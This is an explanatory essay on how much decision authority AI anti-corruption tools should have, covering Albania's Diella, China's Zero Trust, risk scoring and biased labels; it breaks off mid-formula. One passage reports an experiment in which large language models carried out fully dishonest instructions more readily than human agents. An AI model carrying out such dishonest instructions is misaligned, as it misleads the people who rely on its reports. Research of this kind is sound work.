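# Human and AI decision authority in anti-corruption work, and where citizens draw the line

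## Anti-corruption tasks and the degrees of machine authority

Anti-corruption AI tools are systems that predict, detect, report or act on suspected corruption with some degree of autonomy. Governments and auditors use them to analyze tenders, bank records and officials' asset declarations, while journalists and citizens' groups use them on data that the state publishes or someone leaks. Many only list suspicious cases, but some send warnings or publish cases without anyone's approval. The dispute over how far these tools should go is about decision authority, which is the power to decide what happens next in a case rather than only supply information about it.

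### Corruption and its main forms

Corruption is usually defined as the abuse of entrusted power for private gain, as in Transparency International's *What is corruption?* The World Bank uses a narrower definition that covers only public office, according to the *Glossary* of U4, a Norwegian anti-corruption research centre. An employee who sells her company's trade secrets is corrupt only under the wider definition. Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2022) note in *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption* that most AI tools built so far target public corruption. The debate about machine authority has mostly followed that focus.

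Petty corruption is the everyday kind, such as a clerk asking for money to provide an identity card, a school place or a phone line. The sums are small and payments usually leave no record, so an algorithm has little data to analyze unless victims report them. Grand corruption happens at the top of government, such as when a minister takes millions for a mining concession or moves state funds into a secret account. Records may exist, but the people who commit the abuse may also control access to them.

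Procurement fraud is deceit in the state's purchase of goods, works or services. It overlaps with corruption but does not always involve it. Construction firms, for example, can rig a tender among themselves and cheat a ministry that had no part in it. The fraud becomes public corruption when an official leaks the budget, writes the specifications to suit one bidder or takes a kickback, a bribe the winner pays afterwards. Procurement attracts most of the interest in AI because of its size and because a tender leaves a structured record of bidders, dates and prices. Governments spend about US$13 trillion a year on procurement, or one in every three dollars of their spending, according to Salazar (2024) in *Red flags in public procurement*, a guide for the non-profit Open Contracting Partnership.

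### Detection, prevention and prosecution

In a short conference abstract, *Artificial Intelligence as an Anti-Corruption Tool*, Köbis and Starke (2020) split anti-corruption work into three tasks, and much of what follows uses their terms. Detection means finding suspected corruption, and the other two tasks depend on it. Prosecution means investigating, charging and punishing corruption, and has to be impartial as well as effective. Prevention, which they treat as the ultimate goal, means making corruption harder or less likely.

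The same software can serve more than one task. A model that marks a tender as risky before the ministry signs the contract helps to prevent a loss, while the same model run on that tender a year later detects one. U4's 2025 review, *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, classes much of the work on risky tenders as prevention. It also indicates that a false positive (an honest case that the system flags as suspect) does more damage in detection, because detection tools tend to point at a particular person or firm, whereas preventive models often pick out broad patterns or "hotspots".

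Investigative tools are rarer, and the ones U4 describes mostly sort evidence. In its bribery investigation of Rolls-Royce, for example, Britain's Serious Fraud Office used software to pick out legally privileged material among 30 million documents, a much more limited role than deciding whom to charge.

### Four degrees of authority, and one road contract

Köbis and Starke rank anti-corruption technology by how much it does without a person. At the lowest degree, it only stores information, and human analysts have to find corrupt patterns themselves. With a **human in the loop**, an algorithm finds and reports suspicious patterns, but nothing happens until a person approves. With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself, and a person can step in or correct it afterwards. Their example is an algorithm that publishes suspicious cases automatically, so people can influence the process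 only after disclosure. With the **human out of the loop**, the system acts without anyone taking part in the individual case. In 2020, they wrote that this last degree had not yet been implemented.

Suppose a provincial roads department invites bids to resurface a highway. Only one firm bids, and its price is 40% above the department's estimate. Both facts are red flags, features that are associated with corruption but do not prove it, and both are among the 73 procurement indicators in Salazar's guide. The OECD's guidelines on bid rigging (2025) list a winning bid far above the estimate as a warning sign, but add that a high bid may reflect a different view of the costs, and that a firm may not have bid because it was too busy.

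Evidence from procurement is mixed on how useful such flags are. Alexeeva, Queiroz and Ishihara (2011), whose work U4 summarises, found that additional red flags such as single bidding were associated with prices US$91,000 to US$100,000 higher per kilometre in a sample of road projects. But *'Red flags of corruption' in world bank projects*, a study of a small sample of water and sanitation projects, found at least one of 13 common red flags in almost every contract. A system instructed to act on any single flag would have acted on almost every contract in that sample.

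A person or a machine must now decide whether to audit the contract, whether to publish the suspicion, whether to suspend the award, and whether to charge anyone with a crime.

| Degree | Audit | Publication | Suspending the award | Criminal charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on stored data | An auditor, if she happens to find the contract | An agency official or a journalist | The contracting authority | A prosecutor |
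| Human in the loop | System proposes; chief auditor approves | System drafts a notice; an official approves | System recommends; the authority signs | System assembles a file; a prosecutor decides |
| Human on the loop | System opens the audit; chief auditor can call it off | System posts the case; an official can retract it | System freezes the award; the authority can lift the freeze | System files the charge; a prosecutor can withdraw it |
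| Human out of the loop | System alone | System alone | System alone | System alone |

The automatic charges in the last column are hypothetical. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Anti-Corruption Tool (AI-ACT)*, Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2021) say researchers should ask citizens what they think about the possibility of autonomous prosecution, and even of machine verdicts.

Having a human "in" the loop differs from having one "on" the loop in what happens when the responsible person does nothing. If the authority never opens the file on the road contract, the award goes ahead under a system with a human in the loop but stays frozen under one with a human on the loop. Such neglect is common. U4 reports that in Brazil, a government system called Alice emailed auditors more risk alerts than their short-staffed teams could work through, and potential red flags went unreviewed.

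Being able to correct a machine afterwards also helps more with some decisions than with others. If the chief auditor calls off a needless audit, the department has lost some staff time. If the authority lifts a mistaken freeze, the road is finished late. But a retraction may not repair a reputation, and Köbis and colleagues argue that a published accusation causes irreversible losses to people it wrongly brands as corrupt. A human on the loop is therefore a much weaker safeguard for publication than for suspension.

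Even at the highest degree of machine authority, people remain part of the system as a whole, since someone still chooses the data and sets the thresholds. The International Anti-Corruption Resource Center's *Guide to Combating Corruption & Fraud in Infrastructure Development Projects* describes a national road agency that adopted a confidential rule against any bid 30% or more above its estimate. In the next round, the winner bid 28% above the estimate, and the other members of its ring bid 31, 32, 33, 34 and 35% above. An investigation confirmed that somebody had leaked bid data. The rule involved no AI, and it would have stopped the 40% bid in the example, but anyone who knew the threshold could bid just below it.

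### One tool, several degrees

Few real tools fit in a single row of the table. In the Dominican Republic, the procurement agency checks every tender in real time against 21 red flags. Salazar explains that when one comes up, the system emails the public body that is buying, names the flag and suggests next steps. The system sends this warning without human approval, but only an authority with the legal power to do so can cancel the tender or impose a sanction.

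A designer could also set a different degree of machine authority for each step in the road contract case. The system might warn the roads department on its own, freeze the award for ten days unless the authority objects, wait for an official to check the facts before publishing anything, and have no part in bringing a charge. Asking whether "AI or a human" decides in such a case makes little sense without specifying the step.

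The decision not to flag a contract is also easy to overlook. If auditors review only flagged contracts, they make the final decision on those, but the system alone determines that nobody will examine the rest, including any corrupt contracts it misses. This is true even when operators correctly describe the tool as having a human in the loop.

The labels also hide differences in what the human does. Köbis and colleagues (2021) distinguish an investigator who treats a flag as the start of her own inquiry from a reviewer who only confirms or vetoes the algorithm's decision. Both are "in the loop", but the investigator is likely to learn far more about the case. Usage of the terms varies too. The 2020 abstract puts automatic publication under "on the loop", while the 2021 paper divides systems only into those that include people in the decision and those that exclude them. It abbreviates the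 second group as HOTL, which a reader could easily take for "on the loop". The description that respondents read therefore matters more than the label when interpreting any finding about what people accept.

### Who runs the tool, and how researchers ask citizens about it

In top-down deployment, a public authority runs the tool, as when a procurement agency screens the tenders of its own ministries. In bottom-up deployment, citizens, journalists or civil society groups run it to watch those in power, as with a Brazilian bot that posts legislators' suspicious expense claims online. Who runs the tool limits which decisions are available. A citizens' group can publish its doubts about a road contract or lodge a complaint, but it cannot freeze the award or bring a public prosecution, however autonomous its software is.

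Much of the evidence on where citizens draw the line comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly vary the case that respondents read about. In the simplest kind, half the respondents read that an official decides and half that an AI system does, and the researchers compare the average ratings. If the two descriptions differ in several respects at once, researchers cannot tell which difference moved the ratings, a weakness that Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) set out to remedy in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. A factorial experiment builds each description from several features and draws each feature at random, so three tasks, four degrees of authority and two kinds of operator give 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible cases. A conjoint experiment randomises in the same way and typically shows respondents two or more cases side by side to score or choose between. Because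 each feature is drawn independently, the gap in average support between all cases with a human in the loop and all cases with the human out of it isolates the effect of that one feature, averaged over the rest of the design. This average can hide differences between tasks. Human approval might matter a great deal for charges and hardly at all for audits, and researchers will see this only if they compare the combinations. A simpler experiment on public administration in general shows the kind of result to expect. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises this German study by Starke and Lünich (2020), which found that citizens saw AI as less legitimate than human decision-makers, though the gap was smaller when AI supported people than when it replaced them, and that they consistently rejected fully autonomous decisions. Such answers are stated preferences about an imagined case.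 They cannot show how the same people would behave after a real false accusation or a real scandal that the system missed, or establish whether a tool works or whether its use is lawful or fair.

There are four competing positions on how to divide decisions between people and AI. Some would let AI act without officials, at least in a corruption trap, where those charged with fighting corruption are themselves corrupt. Others would have AI flag cases and people decide, which is close to what Gerli (2024), cited by U4, calls a broad scholarly consensus that AI should complement existing efforts. A third group takes a stricter view of the stakes and insists that only people accuse and punish, however much of the earlier work machines take over. A fourth cares less about how much the tool decides than about who controls it, and would give it to citizens, journalists and civil society groups.

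## The case for taking decisions away from officials

The case for letting AI act without officials is strongest in a corruption trap. Köbis and colleagues give examples ranging from police officers who halt investigations for bribes to prosecutors general who bring charges selectively to suit a political agenda. If a detection system there sends its findings to an official for approval, the official can take bribes from suspects to close cases or from their rivals to open them. Köbis and colleagues argue that human decision-makers cannot tamper with the process if there is no human in the loop. They present this as one of the technology's promises, but devote much of the article to its dangers.

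### Why every approval is a weak point

In the road contract example, a case against the roads department might have to pass an auditor, the head of the audit office, an investigator, a prosecutor and the chief prosecutor. If each would independently bury it for money with probability p, the case survives n officials with probability (1 − p)^n. With five officials and p = 10%, 59% of cases reach court. With p = 30%, only 17% do. A fully automatic system replaces all five with whoever controls the software. If there were a 30% chance that this person was corrupt and buried everything, a case would still have a 70% chance of surviving. These figures are invented, but they show why a case can be less likely to survive a long chain of fairly honest officials than a machine controlled by one person who is more likely to be corrupt.

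But the formula applies only if every official has a veto. If any one of the five could send the case to court alone, a suspect would have to bribe all five, and at p = 30% that would work only about 0.2% of the time. A government could get much of the same benefit without AI by letting a second agency take up cases that the first has dropped.

When a case passes through a chain of officials, corrupt officials bury some cases and miss others, and colleagues who saw the file may talk. But someone who controls an automatic system can protect the same friends every time, and no colleague will have handled the file and be able to report it.

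### The premises of the argument

Köbis and colleagues supply the first three premises below. The argument can justify handing decisions to a machine only if the last two also hold.

1. Officials who handle corruption cases often have reasons to bury them or invent them.
2. A machine has no such reasons.
3. If nobody takes part in the individual case, nobody can tamper with it.
4. The machine's mistakes do less harm than the officials would have done.
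5. The people who build, feed and run the machine are not part of the corruption that it looks for.

In a corruption trap, officials by definition have reasons to bury cases. How many of them do so varies, and a country that still has one honest office with the power to act, such as an independent prosecution service, is in a very different position from a country with none.

The idea that a machine has nothing to gain is also plausible. Köbis and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which people bent moral rules for their own benefit, especially when money was at stake or time was short. An algorithm has no relatives to favour and applies the same procedure to the last file of the day as to the first. But they call AI impartial only "in principle", because a model can learn partiality from its data. Their example is MARA, a Brazilian project that uses machine learning to score individuals for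 corruption based on past convictions. If prosecutors spared the governing party's allies for ten years, a model trained on their convictions will tend to rate similar people as safe. Replacing those prosecutors with the model would then preserve the effects of their old decisions. Using news reports instead of convictions would not easily solve the problem, since the number of reports depends partly on how free and how good the press is.

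It is hard to know how much harm the machine's mistakes would do, because measuring an error rate requires knowing which cases were really corrupt, and people hide corruption. Köbis and colleagues describe a trade-off between branding innocent people as corrupt and leaving corrupt ones undetected, but nobody can balance the two well without a reliable count of either error. A corruption trap also makes false positives worse, which advocates of automation tend to overlook. A wrongly accused contractor needs an honest official or judge to clear her name, and the argument for automation starts from the shortage of such people.

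The tamper-proof claim holds for individual cases. If software freezes every award that meets certain conditions and no one can lift the freeze, a bribe to the contracting authority buys nothing. The claim does not extend to the whole system, because someone still sets the conditions. At the road agency described earlier, a ring of bidders needed only a leaked 30% threshold to get past a fixed rule. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends heavily on who controls the system, and Albania is the best-known case.

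### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's portal for online services. AKSHI, the National Agency for Information Society, developed and runs Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the EFE news agency report *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* in El País (Uruguay). That September, two presidential decrees made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence. Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025) describes Diella as the world's first AI system to hold a cabinet-level role.

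Parliament approved Rama's government on 18 September 2025. HuffPost Greece's *Ένταση στην αλβανική Βουλή για την ψηφιακή υπουργό ΑΙ* reports that 82 of the 140 members voted in favour and that the session lasted about 25 minutes. Opposition members threw copies of the constitution at Rama and banged on their desks. The government played a prerecorded speech by the avatar, a woman in traditional dress, that promised decisions free of favouritism, nepotism and corruption.

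Rama promised that public tenders would be "100%" free of corruption. In the same statement, quoted in El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*, he said that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. He has defended the project by calling Albania "a country of cousins", where everybody knows somebody and fair dealings are hard to guarantee. Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) also reports that he presented AI as a way to limit human discretion in tenders.

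The promise of 100% clean tenders is hard to reconcile with the reassurance that officials still make the final decision. According to the tamper-proof argument, tenders become clean because officials can no longer interfere. But an official who makes the final decision can award the contract to a cousin whatever the software recommends. The software might record that the official ignored its advice, which could help prosecutors, but this is an ordinary human-in-the-loop system and doesn't justify a promise of 100%.

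Diella's duties were also unclear. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told El País that it was meant to detect and prevent irregularities among bidders and check whether firms met the requirements to compete. But the Council of Ministers' web page, reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, lists access to services, digital documents and AI in important sectors among Diella's missions and does not mention procurement. In September 2026, a year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. According to El País (Uruguay), Reida Kashta, who heads Albania's Public Procurement Agency, told BIRN that the project was "still in development" and that the team had only just finished drafting the technical specifications.

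### The investigation of the agency that built it

Within months of the appointment, Albania's Special Prosecution against Corruption and Organised Crime (SPAK) was investigating AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi. Prosecutors allege that the two helped rig tenders for a criminal group that won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. They also allege bribes, including wine boxes filled with cash.

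The most serious allegation concerns Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur whose company had filed complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. He says that in August 2025 men put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints. SPAK suspects the group that profited from the tenders of arranging the abduction. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project reported these details, which the Albanian site 24-ore summarises in *OCCRP*.

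These are still accusations, and no court had convicted anyone when the journalists published their investigation. The authorities have seized or frozen about €40 million in assets, and a court placed Karçanaj under house arrest. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reported on 3 November 2026 that she was still under investigation and that the High Court had since replaced the house arrest with a ban on leaving the country and a duty to report to the judicial police twice a month.

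According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, the suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development. EFE reported in September 2026 that there was no sign that anyone had used the platform itself for wrongdoing. The case therefore gives no evidence that Diella has favoured a bidder or stopped anyone else from doing so.

The prosecutors' allegations bear on the premise that the people running the system are not involved in the corruption. If the allegations are true, the agency that controlled an anti-corruption system was rigging tenders, and giving Diella more autonomy would have given its managers more power. Even if they are false, the Albanian government gave the system to an agency without first establishing that its leaders were not corrupt.

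The investigation also counts against the most pessimistic account of the corruption trap. The suspicion came from SPAK, an office of human prosecutors that has handled high-level cases since 2019. Albania modelled it on special prosecution services in Croatia and Romania. About two months after Diella joined the cabinet, SPAK also asked for the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, to be suspended, accusing her of violating equal treatment in public tenders. The Constitutional Court barred her from exercising her duties in February 2026. An honest and protected office can evidently investigate very senior people without giving AI any authority to decide, though Hoxhaj argues that the government also needs stronger preventive measures.

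### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure without a constitutional or legal basis. The opposition had also asked whom the police would arrest if the "minister" made a mistake or helped a fraud, and suggested it would be the programmer.

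The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026) reports that the judges regarded Diella as a platform, not a minister or an institution, and found that it has no legal personality and cannot act independently. They held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official who legally holds the power remains responsible.

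The court's majority did not decide whether the appointment was constitutional. It found that the decrees were not general rules that it could review in the abstract, and that the members of parliament lacked standing to bring a dispute over powers. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They wanted the court to examine the substance because, in their view, a minister must be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility.

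The court's remarks matter more for machine authority than its decision to reject the request. If a tool cannot take over a public power, the Albanian government cannot escape the corruption trap simply by declaring that software now awards contracts. The judges also asked for a clear legal framework, human oversight and a way to suspend the system when someone may have manipulated its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). These safeguards are sensible, but each gives some official a chance to intervene. An official who can suspend the system over manipulated data could also suspend it when it flags a friend.

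### The position in November 2026

On 17 November 2026, Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement and announced a second AI system, called Gjoni, according to Kokonozi's (2026) report for the public broadcaster RTSH, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. The government plans to use AI to analyse risk and prepare documents. It also plans to keep a virtual file on each business through Diella so that firms no longer have to gather papers for every bid. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* adds that work on the new system was only beginning. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes a government video message for the occasion, in which Diella's avatar cited 20,000 interactions a day with e-Albania users and described the transformation of procurement as a task still ahead.

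Albania's experience does not yet show whether an autonomous system reduces corruption in tenders, because no source describes one operating there. Hoxhaj told El País early in 2026 that it was too soon to judge Diella, and by November the project's anti-corruption work had hardly started.

### A system that officials switched off, and one that they kept

A Chinese system called Zero Trust had a longer record. Köbis and colleagues write that it cross-referenced 150 protected databases, including officials' bank statements, property transfers and private purchases, to calculate how likely each official was to be corrupt. Stephen Chen (2019) reported in the *South China Morning Post* article *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off for being too efficient?* that it had caught 8,721 officials since 2012. However, he wrote that it ran in only about 30 counties and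 cities, and that several had since decommissioned it.

If officials turned the system off because it caught too many of their colleagues, they evidently found it harder to manage than a human inspector, which advocates of automation can cite in support of their case. But the evidence for that motive is thin. It comes largely from a researcher on the project, who suggested that local officials might not feel comfortable with the new technology. Nobody has independently confirmed the count of 8,721 either. Researchers also told Chen that the system was poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions, which would be a legitimate reason to stop using it.

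Zero Trust did not have full decision authority either. A disciplinary official told Chen that people checked its results and always made the final decision. Local authorities were also able to turn it off, whatever their motive. An automatic system's independence depends on the officials who control its budget and access to data, and in a corruption trap those officials have the most to lose from the system.

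Ukraine has given software a more limited and longer-lasting role in checking what officials own. Its National Agency on Corruption Prevention runs automated checks, known as logical and arithmetic control, that compare asset declarations with state registers and score the discrepancies. For example, a flat that appears in the property register but not in the declaration raises the score. The agency uses the scores to choose which declarations its staff verify in full, and since 2024 it has also cleared some low-risk declarations automatically.

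Using a fixed rule to select declarations for inspection removes one opportunity for corruption, because an inspector who picks them by hand can spare an ally or pursue an enemy. But it doesn't stop an inspector from taking a bribe at the next stage. A flat registered in a friend's name may never raise the score, and no inspector sees a declaration that the software clears by mistake. The decisions that Ukraine has automated are simple to state as rules and fairly easy to reverse, so its experience offers little support for automatic accusation.

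### Who controls the data, the design and the purchase

The main objection to giving machines high authority is that corruption can move elsewhere. If a contractor can no longer bribe the official who scores the bids, he can try the official who writes the scoring rules, the technician who maintains the database or the agency that buys the software. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital transformation, said of Diella that even the most advanced system depends on the people who build it, feed it data, maintain it and verify its results. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of the Albanian parliament, told El País that AI may become a black box that centralises power where the surrounding institutions lack integrity. She has a political interest in the project's failure, but the risk is general.

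Köbis and colleagues also worry about abuses beyond individual tenders. A government that links bank records, property registers and purchases to look for corruption has also built a means of surveillance. They warn that where the rule of law is weak, those in power can use anti-corruption campaigns against their opponents, and that algorithms may make this more efficient. A government could do this without altering the code, by running the model only on the opposition's mayors.

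Defenders of automation reply that people can audit software in ways they cannot audit a private conversation between a suspect and a prosecutor. An auditor can compare the code in use with the approved version, rerun an old tender to see whether the result changes, and check the logs for late changes to the data. According to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, Rama made a version of this argument in November 2026, when he said that the new procurement process would be open to manual audit and that losing bidders could check every page.

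The best argument for audits is that they need few honest people. A country with twenty trustworthy auditors cannot place one in every contracting authority, but it could have all twenty examine one central system. This is an advantage over trying to make thousands of officials honest at once, and a stronger argument for automation than the claim that a machine cannot be corrupted.

Auditing the software works only if the auditors do not answer to the agency that runs it and the agency cannot edit the logs before the auditors receive them. Audits can also miss corruption that occurs before the software scores any bids. If an official writes the specifications so that only one firm can meet them, the software may score the bids correctly and still give that firm the contract. Nothing in the code or the logs would look wrong. An auditor would have to ask why the ministry wanted those specifications,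 which is the kind of work human investigators already do.

### Dishonesty when people delegate to a machine

Experiments suggest that delegation can change how honest a person is, which the argument so far has treated as fixed. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a task in which participants earned more money for reporting higher die rolls, so they could profit by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The researchers had others instruct a machine to report for them by writing explicit rules, choosing the data it would learn from, or setting a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

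About 95% of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they could set a general goal. Honesty fell less when participants wrote explicit rules, probably because someone who writes "report a six whenever the die shows a one" can hardly avoid noticing that she is asking for a lie.

The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language to human agents and to large language models. People did not consistently ask the models to cheat more often than they asked human agents, but the models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding warnings to the models' instructions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. The models were from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may differ for current ones.

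This research did not measure corruption itself. The participants were not officials, the sums were small, and nobody faced prosecution or pressure from a superior. Still, the results count against the assumption that a machine is safer because it has nothing to gain. It may carry out an improper order more readily than a clerk, who might refuse or report it. In 2022, Köbis and colleagues had raised a related worry, that officials might feel less responsible for whistleblowing once a system had taken over detecting corruption.

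The difference between rules and goals also matters when designing procurement systems. If an agency has to write its scoring criteria as explicit rules, someone who wants a corrupt result must put something corrupt in writing, where an auditor can find it. But if the agency can tell an AI system to get the roads built quickly with reliable partners, that person may get the same result without asking for it.

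## The case for letting AI flag cases and people decide

Most proposals for anti-corruption AI use software only to choose which cases officials look at, and leave the decision to the officials. This fits the scholarly consensus, reported by U4, that AI should complement existing work. The OECD thinks future systems could become more autonomous, but wants people to keep the final say over "sensitive decisions" for the sake of fairness, professional judgement and public trust. It also asks public integrity bodies to give reasons a layperson can understand, let people challenge decisions, and document how they obtained any AI-generated evidence.

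Neither statement settles which decisions are sensitive. An automatic ten-day freeze on an award also complements the auditors' work, though no auditor has approved it. A better argument for the position is that software can read every contract and an audit office cannot, and a mistaken flag does little harm if it only makes an auditor open a file. The strength of this argument depends on how often the flags are right, which depends on how developers produce the scores.

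### How a risk score is made

An audit office that oversees 10,000 contracts a year may have the staff to examine only a few hundred. Its analysts first link records from different agencies, matching the tax number on a winning bid to the company register, and the company's owners to the ministry's payroll. According to *Bots against corruption*, Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts has a tool called Adele that uses the internet addresses of firms bidding in electronic tenders. If two supposed rivals bid from the same address, an auditor would want to know why. But incorrect links create false suspicions. If the software treats two people called Maria Silva as one, an honest supplier may appear to be on the payroll of the ministry that hired her.

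The analysts then choose red flags and turn them into numbers. U4 reports that Portugal's audit court has developed 37 indicators. Some are fixed rules, such as whether officials signed the contract before the date of the award decision. Others are ratios, such as the estimated value divided by the contract price, and others come from a model of collusion between bidders. The wording of tenders can also help. When Katona and Fazekas predicted which Hungarian tenders would attract a single bidder, adding text from about 119,000 contracts raised their accuracy from 77% to 82%. A single bid is only a red flag, however, and predicting one is easier than predicting corruption.

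To train a model to weigh each flag, analysts need labels, which are records of whether past cases were corrupt. These usually come from audits, convictions, fines or news reports. During training, the software searches for the combination of flags that best separates cases labelled corrupt from the rest. The analysts hold back some labelled cases to test whether the model also works on cases not used in training.

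In *Preventing rather than punishing*, Gallego, Rivero and Martínez (2020) compared two common kinds of model on Colombian contracts. Lasso drops most features of a contract and adds up the weighted values of the rest, so an auditor can see why a contract scored highly. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It predicted better in all their tests, but its scores are much harder to explain. An agency that follows the OECD's advice to give understandable reasons may have to accept a less accurate model.

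The finished model gives each new contract a risk score, and the office sets a threshold for audits. It might take the 300 highest scores because it has time for 300 audits, or it might take every contract above a certain probability. Auditors request the files for these contracts, interview the people involved, visit the site and decide whether anything is wrong. Ideally, the analysts then add the results to the training data.

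People also have to keep updating the flags. The European Commission describes an early-warning system in Valencia in which staff write new database queries as they discover new situations. A commission with members from every department discusses possible changes and real cases. This brings in people who know how procurement works, but the departments under scrutiny also learn what the system looks for.

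### Labels from past enforcement

A contract is usually labelled corrupt because the state caught someone. Suppose two ministries sign 5,000 contracts each, of which 100 are corrupt. Diligent inspectors in the first ministry catch 50 of them, while lazy or bribed inspectors in the second catch 10. A model trained on these cases will rate the first ministry's contracts as five times as risky, although both ministries are equally corrupt. If the audit office sends its staff where scores are high, they will find more corruption in the first ministry, and the new cases will reinforce the pattern.

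Critics object that Mara, the Brazilian tool that uses past convictions to score civil servants' corruption risk, may focus on agencies with strong internal oversight and overlook corruption elsewhere, according to U4. A civil servant could receive a higher score partly because her agency is good at catching her corrupt colleagues.

Testing may not reveal this bias, because the held-back cases come from the same records. In the example of the two ministries, a model that flagged nothing in the second ministry could still find 50 of the 60 known cases, or 83%. But it would find at most half of the 200 corrupt contracts, and an agency could truthfully report the 83% without knowing this.

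Gallego and colleagues faced several versions of the problem in Colombia. They counted a contract as malfeasant if the Comptroller General's office had sanctioned its supplier. Because they did not know when the offence took place, they applied the label to all of that supplier's contracts from 2011 to 2015, so an honest contract could be labelled malfeasant. The models also rated contracts from Bogotá and other populous areas as riskier. The researchers think this is partly because anti-corruption agencies are more active there and partly because big places sign larger and more complex contracts. A second list, of suppliers that public bodies had fined for breach of contract, may miss corrupt suppliers because, as the researchers point out, corrupt officials are unlikely to punish their own accomplices.

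Random audits go furthest towards solving the problem, because the labels they produce do not depend on whom the government already distrusted. *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy* (Ash, Galletta and Giommoni, 2021) describes how Brazil's federal government began selecting municipalities by lottery in 2003 and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for about two weeks. The labels still depend on what auditors can recognise, and a model trained on these audits may not work in São Paulo, because the lottery excluded cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants.

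Turning the auditors' reports into labels also takes a lot of reading. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) automates this by extracting measures such as the number of irregularities from Brazilian audit reports, and checks them against hand-assigned labels. The method makes it easier to cover more municipalities, but it cannot detect corruption that the auditors did not write down.

Some researchers avoid enforcement records. *VigIA: prioritizing public procurement oversight with machine learning models and risk indices* presents models that predict outcomes recorded by the procurement process. Gallego and colleagues similarly predicted which contracts would need more time or money. Extensions appear in the data whether or not anyone investigates, so this label avoids the bias that comes from choosing whom to investigate. But contracts run late for many honest reasons, and the researchers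 use extensions as a measure of inefficiency. A model that predicts extensions is useful to an anti-corruption agency only to the extent that inefficiency and corruption occur together.

Analysts can also look for unusual cases, which doesn't require labels. *Computational surveillance of Colombian public pharmaceutical procurement using public administrative data* does this for 161,830 medicine contracts from 2020 to 2025. It uses z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies from the average. If similar contracts cost 100 million pesos on average with a standard deviation of 20 million, one that costs 160 million has a z-score of 3. An auditor might ask about it, but the buyer may have paid more because of a shortage. The method also fails if most suppliers overcharge, because the average price is then inflated too.

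### How often the flags are right

Suppose 200 of the audit office's 10,000 contracts are corrupt. A model catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 honest ones, which gives 160 true flags and 490 false ones. Only about 25% of the flags are right, because 5% of the honest contracts is more than all the corrupt ones.

The office could raise the threshold so that the model catches only 50% of the corrupt contracts but wrongly flags just 0.5% of the honest ones. It would then get 100 true flags and 49 false ones, so about 67% of flags would be right, but it would miss 100 corrupt contracts instead of 40.

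Even the looser threshold is much better than choosing contracts at random. The office could expect to find 13 corrupt contracts in a random 650, compared with 160 when it follows the model. An audit office should accept a list on which three out of four contracts are honest, as long as everyone who uses the list understands this. If a newspaper printed the same list under the heading "corrupt contracts", it would defame 490 honest suppliers.

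Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The model with the looser threshold classifies 94.7% of contracts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen corrupt case higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. But even when a model has a high AUC, most of the cases it flags can be false positives.

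In Gallego and colleagues' study of contracts in Colombia, the model with the highest AUC, 0.91, predicted whether a contract's supplier was on the list of firms fined for breach of contract. Yet only 25 of the 100 contracts it ranked highest, and 10% of the top 1,000, involved a listed supplier. The models that predicted Comptroller General sanctions and contract extensions had lower AUCs, but the researchers report that over 60% of their top 100 contracts were correct, falling to 20% of the top 1,000. For an agency that can audit only 100 contracts, accuracy in the top 100 matters more than AUC.

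### Why an audit and a charge need different thresholds

Whether 25% is good enough depends on what will happen to the flagged contracts. Let p be the probability that a contract is corrupt, C_FP the cost of acting against an honest contract (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of leaving a corrupt one alone (a false negative, or missed case). If the office acts, its expected cost from mistakes is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. It should therefore act when

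p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

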